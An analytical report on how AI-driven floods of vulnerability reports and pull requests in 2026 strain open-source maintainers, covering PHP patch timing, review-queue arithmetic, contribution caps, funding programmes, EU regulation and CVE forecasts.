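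Users then had to install the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the package and whether it had arrived. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions the project no longer supports. Cisco's Talos security group estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

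By 30 October, however, the feared mass hacking had largely not happened, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). The weeks of preparation probably helped, though the flaws may also have been harder to exploit than expected.

### Did the PHP patches hold?

The fixes seem to have worked so far, but they left a related flaw open. Two days after the release, the PHP team warned of another way to run code on a server, through the feature that reports upload progress. The PHP team's *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026) explains that an attack works only if a site combines an unusual configuration with code that changes one of its settings while running. The team gave the flaw its own CVE number and left the fix for the next regular release.

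The original advisory already listed switching off that feature as one of its temporary protections, which suggests that the new flaw is closely related to the second PHP2Shell flaw. In Project Zero's terms, the October fixes look correct but perhaps not comprehensive. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that the planned update would also cover other critical issues, all requiring uncommon set-ups.

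It is less clear how much review the fixes received. Barnes names the developers who wrote them but no separate reviewers. Chainguard helped with testing, and distributors received the patches early, so outside engineers had some chance to spot mistakes. Another week of review might have caught the upload flaw, which affects very few sites, but it would have left the web exposed to two serious flaws while a video of an exploit was circulating.

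### A rule for deciding

A project can compare the expected harm from waiting with the expected harm that review prevents. It should ship first if

*p* × *H* > (*w*₀ − *w*₁) × *B*

where *p* is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw while the patch waits for review, *H* is the harm if they do, *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the chances that the patch is wrong without and with review, and *B* is the harm a wrong patch causes.

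Suppose exploitation would do 100 units of harm and a wrong patch would do 10. Suppose also that review cuts the chance of a wrong patch from 20%, the rate for the best agents in Team Atlanta's test, to 8%. The harm values and the 8% are invented.

| Chance of exploitation during review | Expected harm from waiting | Expected harm that review prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.2 | Review first |
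| 30% | 30 | 1.2 | Ship first |

The break-even point is a 1.2% chance of exploitation. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but a maintainer only has to judge whether it is above or below 1.2%, which in many cases will be obvious.

In this example, even if reviewers catch and correct only 32% of the wrong patches, review prevents 0.64 units of harm, slightly more than the 0.5 units that waiting causes.

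Whether to review first depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose the 30% chance is spread evenly over a five-day wait, or 6% a day. A reviewer who starts immediately and takes two hours adds only 0.5% to the risk, so reviewing first is again the better choice, as it is for any delay of up to about five hours. Patches usually spend most of the review delay waiting in the queue, so a project should try moving an urgent patch to the front before it considers skipping review.

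The rule also assumes that the person deciding cares equally about both kinds of harm. Maintainers may not, because users will blame them for a patch that breaks a website but mostly blame the attackers for a break-in. That makes the PHP team's fear of shipping the wrong fix in 2024 understandable, but users bore the risk of the delay.

### When a wrong patch points to the flaw

Some wrong patches do more damage than the simple rule allows for. A patch that leaves the flaw open shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe. If a patch closes the flaw but breaks a feature, users are annoyed, but the project can repair the feature. In Team Atlanta's test, about two in five wrong patches treated only the symptom or added a guard that was too weak.

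Suppose half of the wrong patches leave the flaw open, and publishing one of these raises the chance of exploitation to 30%. Without review, 10% of all patches leave the flaw open, and they cause an expected 3 units of harm. With review, 4% do, and the expected harm falls to 1.2 units. Review therefore prevents 1.8 units of harm from these patches, plus 0.6 units from patches that only break something. The total is 2.4 units, twice as much as before, so the break-even chance of exploitation rises to 2.4%.

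This argument is much weaker once attackers already know about the flaw, because they can learn little from the patch. In the 30% example, shipping immediately would still avoid about 27 of the 30 units even if one patch in ten left the flaw open. A patch that blocks only the attack in current use may then be worth releasing, as long as the maintainers say openly that it is partial and keep working on the cause.

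### Ways to gain time

**Temporary mitigations** reduce the danger without changing the program's code. For PHP2Shell, site owners could switch off upload progress, limit the size of requests or rely on firewall rules. These measures are easy to undo, so they need less review than a patch, but the PHP team warned that they blocked only particular routes and did not make a site safe. One of the measures removed PHP's memory limit, which protects a server against programs that use too much memory. Publishing a mitigation also helps attackers by naming the feature to attack.

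**Staged release** sends a patch to a small group first. If the patch breaks something for one user in 1,000, sending it to 10,000 people should produce about ten failures before everyone else receives it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike skipped this precaution and sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Crashes and complaints can reveal that a patch broke something, but not that it left the flaw open. Attackers can also study the new version as soon as the first group has it, so the stages for an urgent fix should last hours, not weeks.

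**Quick rollback** limits the harm from a patch that breaks something, but it also restores the vulnerability, which attackers can now find by studying the fix. It is often better to write a second patch, or to switch off the affected feature until one is ready.

**Review after merging** lets the fix go out now and gives a reviewer a few days to finish checking it. Late review can still find real problems, as when Trail of Bits found 21 regressions in its own merged patches. But the review may never happen once the emergency is over, so the project should name a reviewer and a date before shipping the fix. It should also limit this option to people it already trusts, because a malicious contributor could invent an emergency.

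### Who can use them

These options depend on how much control the project has over the copies that people run.

| Software | How a fix reaches users | Realistic options |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | The operator updates its own servers | All four, with rollback in minutes |
| Browser | It downloads updates itself and applies them at a restart | Staged release, and a second fix within days |
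| PHP | Distributors package the fix and site operators install it | Mitigations, and packages prepared in advance |
| Library inside a device | The manufacturer builds a new version, which the owner may have to install | Full review before release, and private warning to manufacturers |

A browser maker can take more risks than most software makers because it can correct a mistake quickly. Google lets company administrators force Chrome to restart if employees keep putting it off, and on Macs Chrome now restarts by itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google also offers a version with a slower release schedule, called Extended Stable, for organisations that must vet every change and accept a longer patch gap in return for fewer unexpected changes.

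The developers of a library inside routers or medical devices have almost none of these tools. They may not know which products contain their code, and they can't recall a bad version. Devices may wait months for a fix anyway, so a few more days of review add little delay, while a wrong patch could stay in a device for years. Publishing even a correct fix exposes every device whose manufacturer never adopts it, so warning manufacturers early helps more than saving a day on review.

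## How are projects limiting submissions and adding reviewers?

Moving an urgent patch to the front of the queue helps that patch but delays the others. To shorten the queue, a project has to accept fewer submissions or find more people to handle them. Some measures that projects have tried reduce the total work, while others only move it to someone else or discard submissions that might have been useful.

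### Ending the rewards for reports

Until the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Stenberg ended it because people were sending large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake, because GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report and curl could not publish invalid reports or label them as slop there. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

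The number of reports had dropped substantially by then, perhaps partly because of the change of platform. It later rose again, but the reports were better. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Stenberg as saying in April that slop was no longer a problem. A larger share of reports described real vulnerabilities than in 2024.

So ending the bounty seems to have discarded mostly junk, though better AI models probably also improved the submissions. Christopher Robinson is chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. He told Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that the shift from junk to genuine findings came that same spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to their strongest security models.

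Projects will keep receiving genuine findings without a bounty. OpenSSL's team said in August that it was getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Stenberg expected good reports to make the overload worse, because somebody has to deal with the flaws they describe.

### Making reporters do more of the work

The Linux kernel has a private mailing list for security reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called it "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. Because the list is private, they can't see that someone else has already reported a flaw. Torvalds asked reporters to read the documentation, write a patch, and add something of value to what the AI had produced.

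If a reporter attaches a good patch, the reporter does the design work instead of the maintainers, but a maintainer still has to review the patch. Attaching patches also does nothing about duplicates. When five people report the same flaw, a maintainer can close four of the reports, but if all five attach a patch, somebody may have to compare them.

Requiring a proof of concept is more reliably useful. GitHub now requires reports about its own products to include a working one that shows a concrete effect on security. It closes reports in categories it has already ruled out, which can lower the sender's reputation on HackerOne. CNCF is less strict and warns reporters that reports without a proof of concept will get low priority. It also asks them to test their suggested fix and have a person read everything before sending it.

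Requiring a demonstration can reduce the total work as well as shift it to reporters, since a demonstration that takes a reporter's agent a few minutes may save a maintainer hours of investigation. But projects may ignore real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. The first PHP2Shell flaw, for example, had low priority while nobody had a practical attack. Some AI models also refuse to write exploits, in which case CNCF expects reporters to write the exploits themselves.

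Better documentation can prevent bad reports from being sent. CNCF advises projects to publish their threat model and their rules for an acceptable report, and recommends Chrome's guidance as an advanced example. Trail of Bits had the most consistent results with files such as AGENTS.md, which direct a model to the documentation it should consult. It found that models tend to rate everything as critical without such guidance. It considers finding duplicates the easiest task to automate, because even simple AI tools are good at comparing a new report with the open ones, especially if given the lines of code each one concerns.

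### A cap on open pull requests

GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* announced in May 2026 that maintainers would be able to limit how many PRs a new or unknown user can make. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains the rules. A project sets the maximum number of PRs that anyone without write access can have open at once. PRs opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit, but drafts do not. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.

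The cap limits how many PRs one person can have in the queue at once, not how many they can send over time. With a cap of three, a person can send three new PRs every day if the maintainers close them within a day, but only three a month if the maintainers take a month. The cap therefore gives less protection to a project that rejects bad PRs quickly.

The cap also applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop someone from sending one PR to each of several hundred projects. GitHub acknowledges this and is looking for ways to detect it. In the study of PRs that maintainers called slop, each person sent fewer than two on average, so a cap of three would probably have stopped only the most prolific senders.

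GitHub quotes three maintainers who like the feature. One of them, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, says it has made his team want to review PRs again. GitHub chose the quotations for a product announcement and gives no figures for the feature's effect on the queues. Still, morale matters when most reviewers are volunteers.

A few projects have gone further and stopped accepting code from outsiders. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* describes how Ladybird, a web browser in development, did this in 2026, as did OpenAI's Codex and the drawing tool tldraw. Ladybird still accepts security reports and technical feedback. Critics asked whether such a project is really open source and worried about depending on so few people. Defenders pointed to the database SQLite, which has long taken bug reports but strictly controls who contributes code. Under this policy, maintainers no longer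 have to review strangers' security patches, but they must write every patch themselves.

### What DataFusion tried

Apache DataFusion is a query engine, software for searching and combining data, that developers build into databases and analysis tools. Most of its PRs are ordinary features and bug fixes, not security patches, but its experience is unusually well documented. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, by DataFusion maintainer Lamb (2026), reports that the project had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first PR each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 PRs in under three hours.

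DataFusion set a limit of three open PRs, not counting drafts, for each person without write access. Lamb says this makes contributors choose the changes that matter most to them and explain why, which helps him decide what to review. But the limit does little if the number of accounts grows, because 200 newcomers with three PRs each could still create a queue of 600.

The project also added a rule that AI agents should open PRs only with meaningful human oversight. Maintainers are now quicker to close PRs that seem to lack it. A script helps identify "prolific authors" who are probably putting little effort into each change, and maintainers close their PRs if they leave review comments unanswered or reply with clearly unedited AI output. Some of the discarded patches may be correct. Lamb had always been reluctant to close PRs, but he came to feel that these contributions were "effectively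 stealing my attention".

The clearest improvement was in automated testing. DataFusion was receiving so many PRs that on some days tests took more than seven hours to start. It now runs them in each contributor's own copy of the project, and the time for tests in the main project has fallen back to minutes. The tests need as much computing as before, but it now comes out of each contributor's GitHub allowance.

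Lamb has also begun to check PRs that somebody else has already approved, partly because some maintainers seem to approve a change just because a coding agent has. This means more reviewing for him, but the results are better:

- One PR started with more than 1,200 lines of changes. The version that the project merged had 191 and showed much more clearly what would behave differently.
- Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the code comments and put them into their own words.
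- Several authors had sent patches that each made one more kind of nested query work, and each patch caused wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped taking them and started on a general design.

The third case is a common problem in security patches, which often fix the reported example but not its cause. A reviewer who looked at each patch separately might have approved them all.

On 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open PRs was still climbing, and he did not expect that to change. The queue might have grown faster without the new rules, but DataFusion did not introduce them as an experiment, so there is no way to tell how much each one helped.

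### Do these filters shut out good newcomers?

Lamb has also changed whose work he reviews first. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he gives priority to people who use the software or have contributed before, PRs that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He used to put newcomers first, but they became so numerous that regular contributors often waited weeks for him, although he admits that his habit of starting too many things at once was partly to blame.

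A capable newcomer can't build a track record if nobody reviews their first patch. Lamb calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and replies that motivated contributors will find a way. He also thinks newcomers lose less than they used to, because AI tools now teach programming well and overworked maintainers have little time to teach.

His first reply is only a prediction. Large projects merged a smaller share of one-time contributors' PRs in 2025 than expected from earlier trends, which is not encouraging. Some of those PRs were surely bad, but a project that ignores newcomers will not find out which ones. The point about AI tools addresses only the loss to newcomers, but the project also loses when a good patch goes unread.

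Lamb ranks newcomers lower but doesn't ban them. A newcomer can move up by persuading another contributor to review the patch, which also spreads the reviewing work. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) concedes that "walls don't build communities". The company plans to exempt people from the cap automatically if, for example, the project has already merged one of their PRs or their account is old enough.

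A good record doesn't prove that a patch is safe, either. Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor in xz, would have passed all these filters. They predict how much effort a contributor has made better than they predict whether the code is right.

Projects that ignore the sender's record also risk losing good reports. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, complains that junk reports have made organisations much slower to handle real ones. He says he may stop sending original research to programmes that can't tell him from someone with no credibility.

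For vulnerability reports, projects can largely avoid this choice by judging the evidence. A stranger can privately report a flaw with a working proof of concept, which a maintainer can check without knowing who sent it. The sender's identity matters more with patches, because running a patch on one input can't show that it is correct.

### Engineers who work with the project

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) begins by asking maintainers whether they need help with confirming vulnerabilities, writing patches, improving automated testing, or longer-term security work. Once the two sides agree, an engineer uses AI models to look for flaws, then reproduces each one and checks it against the project's documentation and threat model. The engineer removes duplicates, corrects the severity ratings, and submits patches the way the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide which patches to accept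 and how to disclose the flaws.

This moves most of the triage and much of the patch writing to people who are paid for it. But the engineers are looking for new flaws, so they also create work that the maintainers would not otherwise have had, at least until somebody else found the same flaws. Each finding takes less effort to handle than an unchecked AI report, but the total effort may still go up.

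Some of the help reduces future work, because maintainers don't have to review mistakes that an automatic check has already stopped. At python.org, Trail of Bits added a scan for security mistakes in the project's automated workflows, fixed everything the scan flagged, and tightened the checks on release files. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not be bug fixes.

### Akrites, the clearinghouse

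In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, OpenSSF and more than 20 founding members launched Akrites to coordinate reports and fixes for important open-source software. The members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several banks. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, reports that each member must pay a fee and lend one to ten engineers, which would give Akrites a staff of between 20 and a little over 200.

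Francis Perron (2026), who directs Akrites' response team, told a security mailing list that Akrites would normally validate a finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before disclosing anything. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, said in August that he had received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. If Akrites catches all the duplicates at that rate, every 1,000 reports will be reduced to about 700, and maintainers will have to deal only with those that prove real.

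Preparing the patch first may save less. Maintainers who know the code may prefer to write their own fix, as aiohttp's did. If Akrites spends a week on a patch and the maintainers then replace it, users have waited an extra week for the fix. Perron said his team would try to involve maintainers early, which should help.

In mid-August Akrites had a first draft of its tools and expected to start taking automated reports in September. It had many reports and a plausible plan, but Robinson gave no number of fixes, so there were no results to judge yet.

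Akrites depends on keeping flaws secret until fixes are ready. Jonathan Corbet, a longtime writer on the Linux kernel, argues that a flaw found by a language model isn't secret, since others can find it the same way, and that treating it as secret may delay the fix. The PHP2Shell case supports his argument, though the embargo did give distributors time to prepare.

Some developers fear that Akrites will take control away from maintainers. Yves-Alexis (2026) quotes a message accusing the Linux Foundation of planning to copy projects and "fix it without you". In its launch announcement, however, the Linux Foundation (2026) promises that fixes will go back to each project on its maintainers' terms, and that Akrites will take over only if an important package has no active maintainer. Much will depend on who decides whether a slow volunteer counts as inactive. Abandoned packages will also be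 the hardest for Akrites to review, because nobody who knows the code is left.

Poireault counts at least five coalitions like Akrites announced within about two months, and the US government launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. These organisations are meant to prevent duplicate reports, but if they don't share their reports with each other, a maintainer could still hear about the same flaw from several of them.

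### Paying people who already know the code

In March 2026, seven companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for open-source security. Two Linux Foundation bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money (Linux Foundation, 2026). It is a large sum for this field. Alpha-Omega's grants since 2022 total just over $20 million, according to Swillus in *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation*.

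Since May, Alpha-Omega has paid for "Security Engineers in Residence" (SEIRs) to work inside open-source communities. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* counts 26 of them in 11 communities, including Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. From surveys that each covered two weeks, it projects about 7,300 findings "validated, triaged or remediated" in six months, or about 11 a week for each engineer. This figure mixes confirming flaws with fixing them. It also can't show whether maintainers are reducing risk and fixing serious vulnerabilities faster, which is what Alpha-Omega has said success should mean.

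Drupal, a system for building websites, has published better figures. When the project planned its grant, it saw that one full-time engineer would probably produce findings faster than volunteers could review them. Its rules also forbid engineers from approving their own fixes. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the project therefore split the money between a fixer, two reviewers and an infrastructure engineer, with others coordinating. Both reviewers came from Drupal's volunteer security team, so the grant partly pays for work they would otherwise have done for free.

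Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October, slightly more than the 250 it published in the previous 30 months. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (Farriss, 2026) reports 28 in June, 74 in September and 106 in October, compared with about eight a month early in the year. The volunteers might have increased their output without the grant, and AI found many more flaws for everyone to fix. Even so, the sixfold increase in monthly advisories is strong evidence that a project can handle far more fixes when it pays for review as well as for finding and fixing flaws.

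Releasing the fixes may be the next bottleneck. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes a security release in November 2025, before the grant, that needed 39 separate sets of changes and came out late. Drupal prepares each security release from the previous release, not from the latest code, so that users get few unrelated changes. Release managers must therefore prepare the fixes separately for every supported version. They estimate that six advisories affecting seven versions could require up to 86 sets of changes.

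Drupal's choice of reviewers also avoids a weakness of programmes that send in outsiders. A skilled outsider can confirm a flaw by running a proof of concept, but may not know what else depends on the code or what its maintainers have promised users. CNCF's principle is that whoever owns the code is also responsible for the fix.

Rust took an approach similar to Drupal's. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* introduces Jacob Finkelman, who has worked on Cargo, Rust's package manager, since 2018. He knows how Rust packages depend on one another but can't know the inside of every package, and he fixes flaws with the packages' owners. A project has only so many insiders to pay, and the money helps most if they can use it to give up other paid work.

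### What the EU now requires of companies

The companies that build open-source code into their products could do some of this work too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and send fuller details within 72 hours. This applies even if the flaw is in an open-source component. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* cites these shorter reporting windows as one reason companies need practical guidance on using AI for security.

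So far the Act requires companies to report, but not to review patches. Its broader duties start in December 2027 under the timetable the EU adopted. Manufacturers will then have to take due care when choosing components and fix vulnerabilities in them. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written.

That should move some triage and patch writing onto companies, which can afford it better than volunteers. But while a company must make sure its own product is safe, the Act doesn't require it to review the fix for the upstream project, or require the maintainers to accept it. If 50 manufacturers use the same library and each sends its own fix for the same flaw, the maintainers will have more to review than before.

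The Act might eventually help pay for that. Article 25 lets the European Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which manufacturers could use as evidence that they had checked a component. The description of a panel in *Open Source & EU Policy* suggests that companies could support maintainers in exchange for lower compliance costs, without the maintainers becoming legally liable. Whether this adds reviewers would depend on the money reaching people who know the code.

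## How large could the backlog become?

A project's backlog stays manageable if the project can review slightly more patches than it receives, but grows for as long as patches arrive slightly faster than they can be reviewed. The available figures are too rough to predict how many projects will have a growing backlog.

### The arithmetic of a queue

The *arrival rate* is the number of patches that arrive in an average week. The *service rate* is the number that reviewers could finish in a week if they always had another one waiting. When reviewers are keeping up, a rule that John Little proved in 1961, now known as Little's law, connects the size of the queue with the time patches spend in it:

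patches in the queue = arrival rate × average time each patch spends there

The queue here includes the patch under review. If 8 patches arrive each week and each stays in the queue for half a week, the project has 4 open patches on average. Maintainers can also use the law to estimate how long a patch stays in the queue. If they usually have 40 open patches and receive 8 a week, each stays about five weeks.

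Predicting the time itself requires assumptions about how patches arrive and how long reviews take. In the simplest random model, patches arrive independently of one another, and a single reviewer takes them in order, finishing some quickly and others slowly. The average time from arrival to decision is then:

1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a project with capacity for 10 patches a week, this gives:

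| New patches a week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open patches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | keeps rising | grows by 104 a year |

Going from 8 patches a week to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the wait four times as long. The reviewer can't save unused time from a quiet week for a busy one. At 12 a week, two patches are left over every week, and after a year a new patch waits more than ten weeks for review.

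Resubmissions can fill the queue even if the number of new patches stays the same. Suppose a project can do ten reviews a week and receives eight new patches a week. If 20% of reviews end with the author sending a corrected version, which also needs review, those eight patches lead to 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 reviews. The project then has no spare capacity, and its queue will tend to grow. If machine checks caught enough mistakes beforehand to halve the resubmission rate, the eight patches would need only 8.9 reviews, and each review would take about 0.9 weeks, including the wait.

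Published fixes can create the same kind of loop. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that when curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, people immediately use AI to search for similar mistakes nearby or omissions in the fixes. If every five fixes led people to find one more flaw, eight original flaws would again become ten.

Unlike in this model, real reports often arrive in batches, such as the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic sent curl in one email. A project that can review 10 a week and regularly receives 8 would need about 22 weeks to clear a batch of 45. The model also assumes that all patches are equally urgent, that the reviewer's capacity never changes and that nobody abandons a patch. In practice, maintainers review serious fixes first and shorten the queue by closing old pull requests without reviewing them. The formula is better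 for showing why waits suddenly get longer than for predicting a particular project's wait.

### How long one report takes

Robinson, the Open Source Security Foundation's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. At those rates, maintainers would have spent 4 to 24 hours a week on reports for the popular project and about 2 to 8 hours a month for the less popular one.

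Some projects now get hundreds of reports at once. At Robinson's estimate of 2 to 8 hours per report, a hundred would take 200 to 800 hours, or 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work. The estimate is informal, and it covers dealing with a report, which might not include reviewing a patch.

Curl's experience suggests that the upper end is realistic. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. The team was receiving three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about 10 reports arrived every day over one weekend that month and the days after it. At Robinson's rates, that is 20 to 80 hours of work a day.

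Most of this time goes into triage. In the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg says that better reports take longer to assess, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. He also says that the flood is limited to vulnerability reports and hasn't reached pull requests. Less than three weeks later, he described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month or so, and curl had cut its limit to two open pull requests per contributor. Reviewing pull requests could therefore become a second bottleneck at curl before the triage bottleneck has eased.

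The slides also cite an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and it is short by curl's standards.

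### What maintainers report

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about generative AI. According to its *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers said contributions had grown since generative AI took off, rising to 69% in large projects. Maintainers estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop", or 31% in large projects.

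Large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, seem to be the worst affected, even though they have more people to share the work. Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers in these projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer, and that burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern. In smaller projects, code quality was still the main concern.

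These figures are respondents' impressions of all kinds of pull requests, not measurements of security patches. The large-project figures come from only some of the 234 respondents, so differences of a few points mean little.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that survey respondents who use AI estimate it saves them about half of their coding time and over 40% of their reviewing time. The estimated saving in reviewing time seems to contradict the survey's finding that reviews are dragging on.

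In the project with 8 patches a week and capacity for 10, arrivals double to 16 if contributors use all the time they save to write more patches. Reviewers who need 40% less time per patch can handle 16.7. By the queue formula, the average wait rises from half a week to a week and a half, even though everyone works faster. The time savings also shrink on harder work, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Tracing the cause of a vulnerability may well be one of those tasks.

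### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities

The number of CVEs published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That is more than twice the 2025 total of 48,185 (Trend Micro, 2026), which was itself a record.

The best-known forecasts come from FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a non-profit association. In February, it forecast more than 50,000 CVEs for 2026, using a new statistical model of past CVE records and publication trends (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In May, Gamblin made his own forecast using exponential smoothing, which extends a series while giving recent data more weight (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). FIRST raised its forecast to 66,000 in June (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026).

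| Forecast made | By | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | FIRST | 59,427 (90% interval 30,012 to 117,673) |
| 5 May | Gamblin | 65,632 |
| June | FIRST | about 66,000 |

The actual total passed all three central figures by September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). At least 34,000 more CVEs followed within the next eleven weeks, or over 3,000 a week. At that pace, the year would end at about 118,000, just above the top of FIRST's very wide February range. FIRST called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" at the time, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). But its median forecast for 2027, 51,018 according to ITPro (2026), is only about half the total already reached by mid-November 2026.

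Gamblin's forecast used four months of 2026 data and was still at least a third too low. He warned that it depended on CVE publication continuing as before, and thought the total might turn out lower. Extending past trends can't account for a new AI model that finds many more bugs.

His report also overstates the February forecast's early error. He found that publications through April were running 46% ahead of the forecast, but he took FIRST's annual figure to be 43,757. The published median was 59,427. If that total is spread over the months in the same proportions, publications were only about 8% ahead through April, and the large miss came later in the year.

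People also disagree about why the total rose. Gamblin attributed nearly all the excess through April to cataloguing. GitHub published 4,313 CVEs in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly by assigning numbers to old advisories that had none. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at under 1% of the total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) instead attributes the rise mostly to AI.

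Gamblin was probably right about the early months, but his data stop in April, the month Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August and thought AI was changing the pace of discovery. Google's counts run higher than Gamblin's, so the two series shouldn't be combined. Gamblin expected growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories, but there was no sign of that by November.

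A CVE total is a poor measure of maintainers' workload because it includes old flaws that needed only a CVE number and leaves out reports that maintainers investigated and rejected. If each of the 100,000 CVEs had taken Robinson's two to eight hours, the work would have totaled 200,000 to 800,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 110 to 440 people. The software industry could easily spare that many engineers, but the work falls on the few people who know each program, and an expert on PHP's memory handling can't readily fill in for one on Linux drivers.

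### Will the surge pass?

The surge may be temporary because the bugs AI is finding are mostly old. Once maintainers fix a 15-year-old bug, nobody has to find it again. If models also check new code before it is merged, as they do for Chrome and as Mozilla said in May it intended to have them do for Firefox, fewer new bugs will replace the old ones.

On the other hand, better models find bugs that earlier ones missed, and AI helps people write more code, which will contain its own bugs.

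A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose current models can find 600 flaws in a program, and each month they find 10% of those remaining. They find 60 in the first month but only 17 in the thirteenth. If a stronger model makes another 600 flaws findable at the start of that thirteenth month, the month's total is 77 instead, and the decline starts again. The surge passes if models stop improving at this task, or if programs run out of flaws for better models to find.

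Stenberg predicts in his slides that the tools will improve, the load will increase and backlogs will grow, but that "eventually the wave probably slows down". In October he expected no decrease within the next several months. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, likewise told Greig that AI-assisted discovery would keep growing in the short to medium term, but neither she nor Stenberg gave a date for the peak.

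The number of security bugs fixed in Firefox has not returned to its 2025 level. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a late September release fixed 76, and *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026) reports that Firefox 159 fixed 167 in late October.

These figures are hard to compare. Mozilla used to group memory bugs that it found internally under a few CVE numbers, and in Firefox 150 three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each bug now gets its own advisory, and that Firefox has released new versions more often since September. With less time between versions, 167 fixes in one release might represent nearly the same monthly workload as 316 did in April, or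 considerably less.

The Firefox bugs don't seem to be getting less serious. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 (65%) as high severity, compared with 180 of the 271 (66%) that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, OpenAI's model found another 81 unknown vulnerabilities after months of searches with other models, and suggested fixes for them. This is good evidence that a new model can add to the supply of known bugs.

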